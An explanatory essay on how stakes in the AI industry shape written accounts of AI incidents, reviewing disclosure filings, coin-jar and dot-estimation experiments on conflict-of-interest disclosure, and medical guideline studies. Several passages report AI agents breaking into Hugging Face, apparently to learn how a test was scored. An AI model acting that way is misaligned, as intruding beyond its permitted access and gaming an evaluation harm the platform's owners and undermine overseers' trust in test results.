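# How reliable are analyses of AI incidents written by people with a stake in the industry?

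## Who writes accounts of AI harm, and what they stand to gain or lose

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms or nearly harms someone. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of these incidents, includes cases as different as deepfaked faces that get past a bank's identity check and a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide. After a serious incident, someone usually writes an account of what happened, and that person often stands to gain or lose from what it says. The developer holds the system's logs, and many of the outsiders who could interpret them work with the developer, compete with it, or are suing it.

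An incident analysis is a written account of what happened in an AI incident, why, and what should change. Its author has a stake if they could gain or lose anything from what it says. Pay and shares are the obvious stakes, but access to a company's systems, reputation, exposure to lawsuits and devotion to a cause also count.

A stake in the industry can create a conflict of interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* gives a widely used definition, which comes from medicine. Professionals have a conflict when their situation puts them at risk of letting a secondary interest, such as money, influence decisions that should serve a primary one, such as a patient's health. For someone writing an incident analysis, the primary interest is informing readers accurately, and the stake is the secondary one. A conflict exists whether or not it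 affects the writer's judgement, so pointing one out is not an accusation of dishonesty. Writers can't dismiss a conflict by saying they would never let it affect them, especially since it may influence them without their noticing. *Principles* also counts professional advancement and favours to family and friends as secondary interests, but conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money, mainly because it is easier to measure and regulate. Disclosure, the usual remedy, tells readers about a conflict but doesn't remove it.

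Accounts also differ in who controls them. A first-party account comes from the organisation whose system or staff were involved. For example, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the July 2026 incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A commissioned inquiry is done by outsiders whom the organisation under study chose, paid or gave access. In an independent investigation, the organisation must not control the investigators' appointment, funding, access to evidence or final text. A familiar example is the US National Transportation Safety Board's work on plane crashes.

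A report with "independent" in its title may still describe a commissioned inquiry. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarised an outside inquiry into the Hugging Face episode that covered "the period OpenAI defined as in-scope", which makes it a commissioned inquiry by the definitions above. Most outside scrutiny of AI companies is of this kind. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluators typically get access when a company volunteers it or hires them, and that the company sets the terms either way.

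### The authors and their stakes

Developers' staff have the best evidence and the most to lose. Their jobs and often their shares depend on the company, and anything they write may end up in court. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains the legal risk. Cataloguing incidents means documenting harms, which plaintiffs need to show in order to sue for damages. Their lawyers can demand internal records through discovery, and a frank account of what caused an incident is close to ideal evidence for them. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand other suits waiting on the result. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and hoped that companies would contribute to it, but eight years later they mostly have not. Even McGregor, who wants far more reporting, advises companies to have in-house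 lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that does not add to their liability.

Companies still sometimes make damaging admissions despite legal risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission that its own training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company that same week. An admission against the author's interest deserves more weight than a denial, even if a company under subpoena may expect the facts to come out anyway.

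Many people who don't work for AI companies own shares in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many of the experts qualified to audit the leading developers hold equity in those companies, and that excluding all of these experts could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, it proposes that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

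For outside evaluators, the main stake is usually continued access to models. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and an evaluator who embarrasses a company may not be invited back. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) explains that researchers who probe models without a company's approval risk losing access or receiving legal threats. Evaluators also have an interest in there being more evaluation. Kalkar and the paper's three other authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and laws that fund outside evaluation would plausibly bring work to bodies like it. This is a reason to look harder at the paper's recommendations, but not to disbelieve its description of access terms, which evaluators' own publications support.

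A competitor may gain from blaming an incident on the other firm's carelessness, but it may also gain from describing the problem as industry-wide. After the Hugging Face episode, Ethan Perez, who leads the alignment team at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, wrote that no laboratory had a robust solution to such problems. This was generous to OpenAI, and it also suited Perez's argument for slower development across the industry. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, grants that when AI companies warn of danger, critics can reasonably accuse them of marketing, blame-shifting and regulatory capture (bending rules to suit the incumbents). Security vendors have conflicting interests, because frightening incidents sell their products but the company under study may be their client, as OpenAI was when it engaged CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the episode.

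Victims know the harm first-hand but usually know little about the system. If they sue, they have to trace the harm to the defendant's product, so their accounts will tend to stress the product's defects and say little about other causes. Advocacy groups already hold positions that an incident can support or undermine, and so do some news outlets. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states the publication's view that AI could pose risks to society at large. It also names the publication's main funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, which the editors say has no influence over stories. Investors who dismiss warnings about AI are committed to the opposite view, but they seldom publish a statement disclosing that commitment.

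Journalists can also have personal ties to the industry. Casey Newton writes Platformer, a newsletter about technology companies, and his fiancé has worked as a software engineer at Anthropic since January 2025. Platformer's *Ethics policy* states, in unusual detail, that the couple live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep separate finances, that the fiancé is not a source and does not pass on confidential information, and that Newton owns no individual stocks. A notice appears at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry. Newton's column on the OpenAI incident, *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, opens with one.

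The notice matters because bad news about OpenAI may be good news for Anthropic, where Newton's fiancé works. The policy does not include whether the fiancé holds Anthropic shares, which would be the most useful fact for judging the size of the stake. Other outlets have different rules. Transformer bars a reporter whose spouse works at an AI company from covering that company directly, but allows coverage of its competitors with disclosure. Under that rule, Newton could still write about OpenAI with a disclosure, but not about Anthropic. Experiments could test how well readers adjust for such a notice.

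### Whether anyone reports the event

People with a stake in the industry can shape an analysis, even one they don't write, through what they disclose. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 and found that developers and the organisations using their systems disclosed few of them. As a result, causes that only insiders could know were missing or under-represented in the data.

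Definitions of an AI incident also leave room for choice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, but the European Union's AI Act requires a report only for a "serious incident", which must involve actual harm. A company that can describe an event as a near miss may therefore not have to report it to the European authorities.

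Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how often companies mention known AI incidents to their investors. They took the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from a July 2026 snapshot of the AI Incident Database and tried to link each to a US-listed company. They excluded most incidents because the company was private or foreign, or because the record did not clearly name an organisation. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, with Alphabet (86) and Meta (81) accounting for more than half. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission over the following twelve months and recorded the strongest mention they found.

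| Strongest mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General risk language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The few incidents that companies disclosed had mostly cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared. The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) reports that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their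 filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but Chincholikar and Chawla found no matching rise in the disclosure of actual incidents.

The basic result looks solid. When the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents, they found nothing their searches had missed, although with a sample that small the true miss rate could be as high as about 7%. Leaving out the five companies with the most incidents lowers the combined share of the bottom two rows from 97.7% to 92.5%. The second row is shaky because an independent coder disagreed with all three of its classifications, and a later review reclassified one as a specific disclosure, bringing that total to five.

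It is safe to conclude from the 97.7% that an investor relying only on the filings could not have reconstructed the public record of incidents, but the figure is not a rate of concealment. Securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and many of these incidents were probably too small to qualify. No general US rule required companies to report AI incidents in those years. The researchers also did not search press releases, earnings calls or company blogs, so a company could have published a full post-mortem on its own website and still be counted as silent. And because the database draws on media reports, it omits failures that never reached the press.

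### Scope, evidence, blame, wording and timing

An incident analysis starts with a scope, which sets the dates, systems and questions the investigation may cover. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, openly described working within a scope set by OpenAI. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for anyone to download, METR reviewed how the company checked whether a malicious user could retrain the model into something dangerous. This was a safety review, not an incident analysis, but the terms are of the same kind. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and the review did not cover whether releasing the model was a good idea.

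OpenAI also chose the evidence, which consisted of a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from tests on a different model. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its text, and OpenAI asked for one cut. METR had recommended clear criteria for when a model counts as highly capable of causing harm, and its assessment of OpenAI's response mentioned differences between the draft and published papers. OpenAI considered the draft confidential, so the reference was removed. METR says that its conclusions did not change, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But OpenAI was in effect exercising a power to remove material from a report about itself, and readers know about the cut only because METR described it in a footnote.

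An author's stake in the industry probably has the most scope to influence how they assign blame. Suppose a hospital's triage software misses a case of sepsis after a contractor has set it up wrongly and a nurse has dismissed an alert. The developer can blame the contractor or the nurse, the family's lawyer can blame the software, and each will be correctly identifying something that contributed. They disagree about the root cause, which is the underlying condition without which the incident would not have happened, as distinct from its immediate trigger. An honest analyst may find several possible root causes. The AI Incident Database hosts more than one classification scheme on the assumption, shared by Sidhu and colleagues, that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. An author with a stake can therefore choose whichever defensible cause suits their interests.

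An account can mislead without containing a false sentence. If a company's AI has already produced harmful output, a risk factor warning that it "may" do so is true, but readers cannot tell from it that the harm has happened. Word choice can mislead in a similar way. McGregor notes that many companies collect complaints, bug reports and "model flaws", which serve some of the same purposes as incident records without using the words "harm" or "incident". Checking each sentence for accuracy will not reveal these problems, so the reader has to ask what someone with the same evidence and no stake would have included.

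Companies can gain by delaying accounts of harm, and accounting research that Chincholikar and Chawla review suggests that managers sometimes hold back bad news. The EU's AI Act limits such delays by requiring companies to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, deaths within ten and most other cases within fifteen. But a report written in two days can draw only on the evidence gathered by then, so some of it will be wrong regardless of anyone's interests.

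Newton's column has an example of such an error. Newton had been writing that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, and corrected this when outside researchers found that most of the agents were after information about how the test was scored. The mistake did not visibly help Anthropic, since the corrected story made its competitor's agents look worse, and Platformer told readers about it plainly. Signs of bias include errors that favour the author's stake, that remain uncorrected after evidence against them appears, or that the author made despite already having that evidence. A single mistake is rarely enough to show whether an author is biased. Sincerity does not rule out bias, because a stake can influence people who are unaware of it.

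### Questions to ask of each account

The same questions apply to a company's blog post, a plaintiff's complaint and a newsletter column:

- Who wrote the account, and who paid for it?
- Which conflicts of interest did the author disclose?
- Who controlled the evidence and the scope?
- Who could change the text before publication?
- What did later evidence show?

A careful reader can often answer the first four questions, at least partly, on the day of publication. Those questions concern the conditions under which someone wrote the account, and an account written under bad conditions can still be accurate. Only the last question tests the account itself, and for most incidents nobody ever gets to ask it.

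Later evidence usually comes from documents a court compelled, a recording a regulator obtained, or logs kept by somebody outside the company. It tends to emerge in large and disputed cases, often ones where people already doubted the first account. Successful concealments and accurate accounts of minor failures don't get a second look. These gaps distort the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Counting how many well-known accounts were overturned by later evidence therefore doesn't tell us how many accounts are wrong.

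## Laboratory experiments on disclosing a conflict of interest

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. But disclosure protects readers only if they can judge roughly how much a stake has distorted an account and correct by that amount, and if disclosing the stake doesn't make the account worse. Economists and psychologists have tested these conditions in the laboratory, usually with games in which one person advises another about an uncertain number.

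### The coin jars

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) started this line of research with *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They recruited 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and assigned each to be either an adviser or an estimator for the whole session. Over six rounds, the students judged the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06 and averaged $18.16. The full figures are in Cain's dissertation of the same title.

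Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote a suggested value on a form, and the experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator. Estimators then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and wrote down their own estimate. The experimenter announced the true value at the end of each of the last three rounds, but not the first three.

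Estimators earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value and less for larger errors, down to 50 cents for an estimate nearly $5 off. In the first arm, advisers earned money on the same scale, and a note on the form told estimators so. In the other two arms, advisers earned more the further the estimator overshot the true value, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. Estimators in one of these arms were not told about the conflict. In the other, a note in large, bold, underlined type just below the suggestion told estimators that the adviser's pay depended on how high they guessed. All advisers also wrote down a private best guess, which earned them up to $2 if accurate.

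| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Suggestion minus estimate | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

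Compared with the shared-interest arm, advisers' suggestions were $3.68 higher when their conflict was hidden and $7.68 higher when it was disclosed. Estimators took $2.27 off the suggestions in the shared-interest arm and $6.02 off when the conflict was disclosed. The additional $3.75 offset about half of the inflation. When the conflict was hidden, they took off an additional $1.08, which offset less than a third. Disclosure seems to have made estimators more sceptical, but not enough to offset the advisers' extra inflation, and their estimates were $1.33 higher than when the conflict was hidden. Neither the larger discount nor the higher estimate under disclosure was statistically significant.

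The choice of baseline matters a lot because almost everyone undervalued the jars, including advisers with no reason to bias their answers. To match the actual value of the coins, estimators who saw the disclosure needed to subtract an average of $6.00 from their advisers' figures, and they subtracted $6.02. They still did worse than estimators who saw no disclosure, because their individual estimates missed by more in both directions. Their errors were significantly larger, and the fall in their earnings narrowly missed significance. The coin-jar results are therefore better evidence that disclosure left people unsure how much to discount than that it left them with inflated beliefs about the jars' value.

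### House prices and the replication

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) changed the estimation task to house prices, which people can judge better. In the version reported in Cain's dissertation, 261 people took part, and estimators guessed the sale prices of four homes near the Carnegie Mellon campus. Estimators had a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house. Advisers also had its tax valuation and the sale prices of comparable homes. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so an adviser could gain or lose a reputation. Advisers who disclosed had to write the disclosure by hand. In a fourth arm, advisers shared the estimators' interests and disclosed nothing.

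The homes had sold for about $190,000 on average. In both shared-interest arms, suggestions averaged about $204,000 and estimates about $203,000. With a hidden conflict, suggestions averaged $236,000 and estimates $221,000. With a disclosed conflict, they averaged $255,000 and $230,000. Compared with the shared-interest arm with disclosure, a disclosed conflict added about $51,000 to the suggestion, and estimators removed about $25,000 of that, again about half. This time they discounted too little on any baseline. They would have had to take off about $65,000 to reach the sale prices, and they took off $26,000.

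Estimators earned significantly less when the conflict was disclosed ($0.87 a house) than when it was hidden ($1.37), although disclosure was meant to protect them. Their estimates were higher with disclosure, but not significantly. Feedback about true prices did not visibly help them, but they received only two rounds of it.

Sunita Sah of Cornell University later ran a direct replication of the main study by Cain and colleagues. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made estimators guess higher, guess less accurately or discount the advice more. When she pooled the two studies, however, estimators earned less money when the conflict was disclosed. A public atlas of replications lists this one as a success and includes no later attempt. The evidence for an effect on advisers is therefore stronger than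 the evidence for an effect on the people they advise.

### Why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing

Cain and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. The first is moral licensing, in which people feel free to act on self-interest after doing something creditable, such as disclosing a conflict. Advisers who would normally feel guilty about misleading someone feel less guilty once that person has been warned. The second is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect the warning to make people discount what they say, so they raise the number they give to compensate. Cain compares this to "yelling even louder" at an audience that has covered its ears.

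Strategic exaggeration requires someone writing up an AI incident to think about how readers will react and adjust the text accordingly. Moral licensing could affect an author who is trying to be fair but becomes less careful after disclosing a conflict of interest. In the coin-jar game, both mechanisms raise the suggestion, so the averages can't show which one caused the increase.

Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, tried to separate strategic exaggeration from moral licensing by measuring how advisers expected people to react. Advisers did not expect disclosure to change much, so they had little reason to exaggerate strategically. Moral licensing predicts that advisers will find deception more acceptable after disclosing, but they did not. Deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, so there was no increase for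 either mechanism to explain.

*Unintended Effects of Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Stoll, 2020) also failed to confirm its hypothesis. Stoll analysed the data in three ways because some answers were extreme, and a backfire appeared only after trimming those answers to within a set distance of the median. Games that let people name any number are prone to extreme answers. In the coin-jar study, the researchers dropped two suggestions, one cent and $4,000, from one adviser in the disclosed arm. Keeping them would have made the average inflation in that arm look far larger, so the exclusion did not produce the result.

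*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found the backfire again in its first experiment, with 97 pairs of people from Pittsburgh. Advisers were told how many dots were filled in on a large grid, while the people they advised saw only a tiny corner of it. Advisers earned $5 if the other person guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Their advice averaged 29 dots above the true number without disclosure and 92 above it with disclosure. Honest uncertainty cannot explain the backfire in this experiment, because every adviser knew the answer.

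### Why the warning does not help readers enough

Participants in Sah and Loewenstein's experiment who were told about the conflict of interest reported less trust in the advice. On average, however, they did not discount it at all, and their guesses were 100 dots too high, a slightly larger error than that of the advice itself.

Part of the explanation may be anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. In a test described in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population, then 281 million, after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from somebody trying to get an artificially high or low answer out of them, and others that it was random or that its author might have had a motive. The figures strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant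 difference. If this carries over to incident analysis, whoever publishes the first estimate of how many users an incident affected has an advantage that a conflict-of-interest notice won't remove.

Disclosure can also put pressure on people to do what the adviser wants. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found over six experiments that people could trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they now knew what the adviser stood to gain. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) examined the related worry that turning down the advice will look like an accusation of bias. A patient may feel this strongly when face to face with a doctor. The pressure probably matters much less for published accounts, because readers can disbelieve a company's blog post in private, except perhaps for journalists and evaluators who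 need to stay on good terms with the company.

Disclosure may also make readers think better of the writer. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, suspected that people trust an adviser more for admitting to a conflict. When advisers added that the law required the disclosure, people discounted the advice more. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, came closer to the conditions of published writing by testing short, clear disclosures in online blogs, where readers see them among other content. As the title suggests, readers can take a declared tie to an industry as evidence that the writer knows it well. That inference can be right, since insiders usually do know more.

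In a more recent survey experiment, summarised by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, researchers asked economists and members of the US public how conflicts of interest affect their trust in research papers. Trust fell by 28% on average. The researchers' definition of a conflict included cases where an interested party controls access to the data, as AI companies do with most outside evaluators. By that definition, 65% of the papers in a year of the *American Economic Review* had a conflict. The result shows that readers trust a paper less when someone asks them about a conflict, but nobody knows whether 28% was the right reduction for any particular paper.

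### When disclosure helped

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, thought that the coin-jar game gave advisers too much freedom, because real investors can leave an adviser they distrust or try to get the adviser punished. They paired 202 students as advisers and investors for a single round. Each investor divided 100 points between cash and a risky asset, and also predicted the asset's value, a whole number from 1 to 100. A prediction within 10 of the actual value doubled the investment, and any other prediction halved it. Advisers knew that the value lay between 26 and 50, so the honest suggestion was the midpoint, 38. But if the investor bought any of the asset, the adviser earned a bonus equal to 40% of the investor's prediction.

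In some sessions investors could also commit in advance to a sanction that applied if the investment lost money. The investor then paid 10 points, and the adviser lost 25 points if the advice was more than 10 away from the true value of 32.

| | Average bias in advice | Average error in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no sanctions | 20 | 22 |
| No disclosure, sanctions | 20 | 23 |
| Disclosure, no sanctions | 15 | 22 |
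| Disclosure and sanctions | 10 | 14 |

Disclosure alone did not significantly change the advice, and sanctions alone did not change it at all. Together they halved the bias and made predictions clearly more accurate. Only 15% of the investors who knew about the conflict chose to sanction, so advisers still stood to gain by exaggerating. Raising the investor's prediction by 20 would earn an adviser 8 points, against an expected fine of less than 4. Advisers presumably exaggerated less because they overestimated the risk of a fine or disliked being punished, whatever the size of the fine.

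In *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, Koch and Schmidt (2010) reproduced the backfire from disclosure seen in the coin-jar experiment, then found that it shrank or even reversed as participants gained experience and advisers built up reputations. In an earlier version about auditors, *Disclosing conflict of interest* (2006), they concluded that the backfire might have appeared only because the participants were beginners. In both versions, they also found that disclosure could make it harder to build a reputation.

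Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, got a less encouraging result. Their 72 participants played up to 29 rounds in which clients chose between two advisers on the basis of star ratings from earlier clients. Advisers saw photographs of two coin jars and estimated the value of each. They earned 75 cents whenever a client picked them and another 50 cents if that client then chose Jar A. Without disclosure, advisers valued a jar about the same whether or not it carried the bonus, so concern for their reputation seems to have kept them honest. With disclosure, they valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it carried the bonus. That is a small bias for jars worth about $18, and in some versions of the analysis it was only marginally significant. Clients did not give lower ratings in response to it. Deck and Tracy point out that the bonus was small compared with what advisers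 earned from being picked, so a larger conflict of interest might bias advice even without disclosure, despite advisers' concern for their reputation.

The effect of disclosure may also depend on what advisers think their role requires. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could lower bias when advisers saw the setting as one where clients come first, and raise it when they saw self-interest as the norm, because disclosing the conflict brought that norm to mind. An engineer writing a post-mortem for other engineers and a lawyer drafting a statement for the same company might therefore respond differently to the same disclosure rule.

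Sah and Loewenstein's other two experiments, which let advisers refuse the conflict, produced the most useful result for policy. Advisers could take $5 if the other person guessed accurately, or $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. In the second experiment, 63% chose the conflicted pay when it would stay secret and 33% when they would have to disclose it. With mandatory disclosure, average advice fell from 62 dots above the truth to 8, and the share of accurate guesses rose from 14% to 35%. Most of those who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons. The third experiment, with 248 alumni of a US university as advisers, added an arm with voluntary disclosure. Under secrecy, 39% of advisers chose the conflicted pay, compared with 16% under mandatory disclosure and about 23% under voluntary disclosure. Every adviser in the voluntary arm who refused the conflict chose to say so.

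The gain came almost entirely from people avoiding the conflict. In the third experiment, advisers who accepted the conflict overestimated the number of dots by about 140 in their advice, whether or not they had to disclose it. Disclosure rules could therefore help where people can still avoid a conflict, for example by persuading a prospective auditor to sell shares in an AI company or an editor to give a story to another reporter. An employee explaining an employer's failure can avoid the conflict only by resigning.

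### How realistic are the favourable experiments?

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure looks beneficial in the laboratory mainly when the experiment makes lying unrealistically obvious. Koch and Schmidt told advisers that the true value lay in a narrow range, but many gave advice outside it and were exposed by the feedback. Church and Kuang's system automatically fined advisers for bad advice. In some of Sah's designs, the medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better, while the financial advisers could plausibly claim to be unsure, so the difference between the groups may have had nothing to do with medical norms. When Sah removed this discrepancy, neither group could plausibly claim to be unsure. Cain and Banker say that this shows only that disclosure can reduce deliberate lying. Outside the laboratory,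 they argue, the usual problem is an adviser who sincerely believes their own biased advice and whom nobody can prove wrong.

The article defends experiments that Cain, its author, helped to run. Its disclosure statement lists no conflicts of interest, which is normal, because these statements seldom cover an author's attachment to their earlier findings. The article still describes Church and Kuang's design accurately. Church and Kuang had conceded that bad advice is often hard to tell from bad luck, and that the threat of sanctions would then have less force.

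The objection can be tested against the designs:

| Experiment | What advisers knew | What the other player could do | Advice after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars | Close view, range of $10 to $30 | Learn true values in later rounds | More inflated |
| House prices | Prices of similar homes | Learn true prices in later rounds, same adviser | More inflated |
| Dots, compulsory conflict | The exact answer | Nothing | More inflated |
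| Dots, optional conflict | The exact answer | Nothing | Less inflated, as more advisers refused the conflict |
| Church and Kuang, no sanctions | Range of 26 to 50 | Decline to invest | No significant change |
| Church and Kuang, sanctions | Range of 26 to 50 | Decline to invest or fine the adviser | Less inflated |
| Deck and Tracy | Photographs of both jars | Rate the adviser on rough evidence | More inflated |

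Most of these results fit Cain and Banker's distinction. Disclosure made advice worse where advisers could pass off bias as honest uncertainty, as in Deck and Tracy's game, even though they had reputations to protect. It helped where the other player could reliably punish them. But the dot experiments show that the distinction needs tightening. Advisers there knew the exact answer, so every inflated suggestion was a lie, and compulsory disclosure still made advice worse. The effect of disclosure seems to depend on whether anyone else can detect bad advice and respond, rather than on whether the adviser is lying. Much of the objection also doesn't apply to the experiments where the conflict was optional, since disclosure worked there without anybody catching a liar. Disclosure might work less well on people who are convinced that money would never influence them, because they would see little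 reason to refuse the money.

The objection also applies to the unfavourable experiments more than Cain and Banker allow. Advisers in the disclosed arm of the coin-jar game suggested $24.16 on average but privately guessed $16.95. They knew about most of that gap, because they had written down both numbers. At least one adviser suggested $96 for a jar they knew held no more than $30. Any sincere bias would show up in the private guesses, which were about a dollar higher in the conflicted arms than in the shared-interest arm. That difference was not significant, though Cain suggests that advisers may have partly talked themselves into their own suggestions. Researchers on both sides have therefore mostly studied deliberate exaggeration, and have much less evidence about analysts who honestly believe a convenient explanation, which is probably the more common case in incident analysis.

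### How far the games resemble incident analysis

Accounts of AI incidents usually share some of the conditions under which disclosure backfired. A company's own staff can't avoid the conflict. Readers know much less than the author and seldom learn the truth quickly, if at all. Root causes are often debatable, so an author who picks the convenient one can plausibly deny bias.

Published analyses differ from the games in other ways. Each estimator in the games worked alone, while a published analysis has thousands of readers, and a single expert who finds an error can tell the others. This acts as a kind of sanction, but only if outsiders have the evidence to find the error. Authors also can't tailor an exaggeration to so many readers, who will discount it by different amounts. AI companies and newsletters publish repeatedly, so they have reputations to protect, and regular readers have some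 chance to learn how far to trust them. Cain expects disclosure to work better for experienced readers such as institutional investors, lawyers and government managers. Later trials tested disclosure with doctors, patients and peer reviewers doing more realistic tasks.

The games also compared a disclosed conflict with a hidden one, but the conflict in a first-party account is never hidden, since anyone reading OpenAI's report on its own agents knows who wrote it. The experiments are more relevant to stakes that readers would otherwise miss, such as an auditor's shares or a columnist's fiancé. Even for those stakes, the laboratory disclosures were unusually informative, because people learned from them which way the adviser wanted them to err. The notice on a Platformer column about OpenAI mentions a tie to Anthropic, but readers have to work out whether that tie would make the column harsher,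 gentler or neither.

Finally, advisers in these games could mislead only by giving a wrong number. Someone writing an incident analysis can also leave things out, such as a warning that staff ignored or a week of logs outside the scope. Estimators who saw a figure of $24 could lower it, but readers of an incident analysis can't correct for a cause that the author never mentioned.

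## Medical experts with industry ties

Doctors who write about a drug's safety do much the same job as people who analyse AI incidents. They take evidence that others collected, decide which parts matter, and tell readers what went wrong and what to do about it. Many of them have ties to drug companies, such as consulting fees, research grants or shares. Since the 1990s, medical researchers have compared those ties with what the doctors wrote, so there is evidence about working experts as well as about the students in the coin-jar experiments.

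### How often conflicted authors favour a product

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies that compared how often authors with and without conflicts of interest recommended a drug or medical device. The studies covered clinical guidelines, reports of advisory committees such as those of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), opinion pieces (editorials, commentaries and letters) and narrative reviews, which summarise research without searching for it systematically.

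The review gives its results as relative risks, which here means the share of conflicted documents that were favourable divided by the share of unconflicted documents that were favourable. If 60% of conflicted editorials recommended a drug and 30% of the others did, the relative risk would be 2. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data, and if it includes 1, there may be no association.

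| Financial conflicts and favourable recommendations | Documents | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Number needed to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 9.1 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 7.7 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 | 2.3 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 | 8.3 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | 7.1 |

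The last column is the number of conflicted documents someone would have to read, in place of unconflicted ones, to find one more favourable recommendation. For opinion pieces, that number (2.3) and the relative risk together imply that about 70% of the conflicted pieces were favourable, compared with about 27% of the rest. For guidelines, the implied figures are about 53% and 42%.

None of the four separate results is statistically significant. The combined result is, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The estimate for opinion pieces is the least certain because the results of the four studies behind it varied widely.

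Opinion pieces still matter most here because they are the closest match to incident analysis. Guideline panels increasingly follow standard methods, and narrative reviews go through peer review. Editorial writers have more freedom to choose what to cite and how to interpret it, which Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest may explain the larger figure for opinion pieces. The writer of a company post-mortem or newsletter column usually has at least as much freedom. Applying the 2.62 to AI would be a mistake, but it is reasonable to expect a stake in the industry to influence a free-form verdict more than a document with a fixed method.

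The true association could be smaller than these figures, because 15 of the 21 studies compared documents that differed in other ways, such as covering different drugs. Conflicted authors may sometimes have been writing about better products. One study avoided this problem by comparing two guidelines on the same psoriasis drug. Only the guideline with conflicted authors was favourable, but a single pair is weak evidence. The true association could also be larger, because 11 studies relied entirely on what authors disclosed. Any author who hid a tie was counted as unconflicted, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

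The most precise result comes from 17,816 individual votes on advisory committees, where members with a financial conflict were 1.14 times as likely as other members to vote for approval (interval 1.07 to 1.21). The difference is modest, in a setting where members have to defend their views in front of colleagues.

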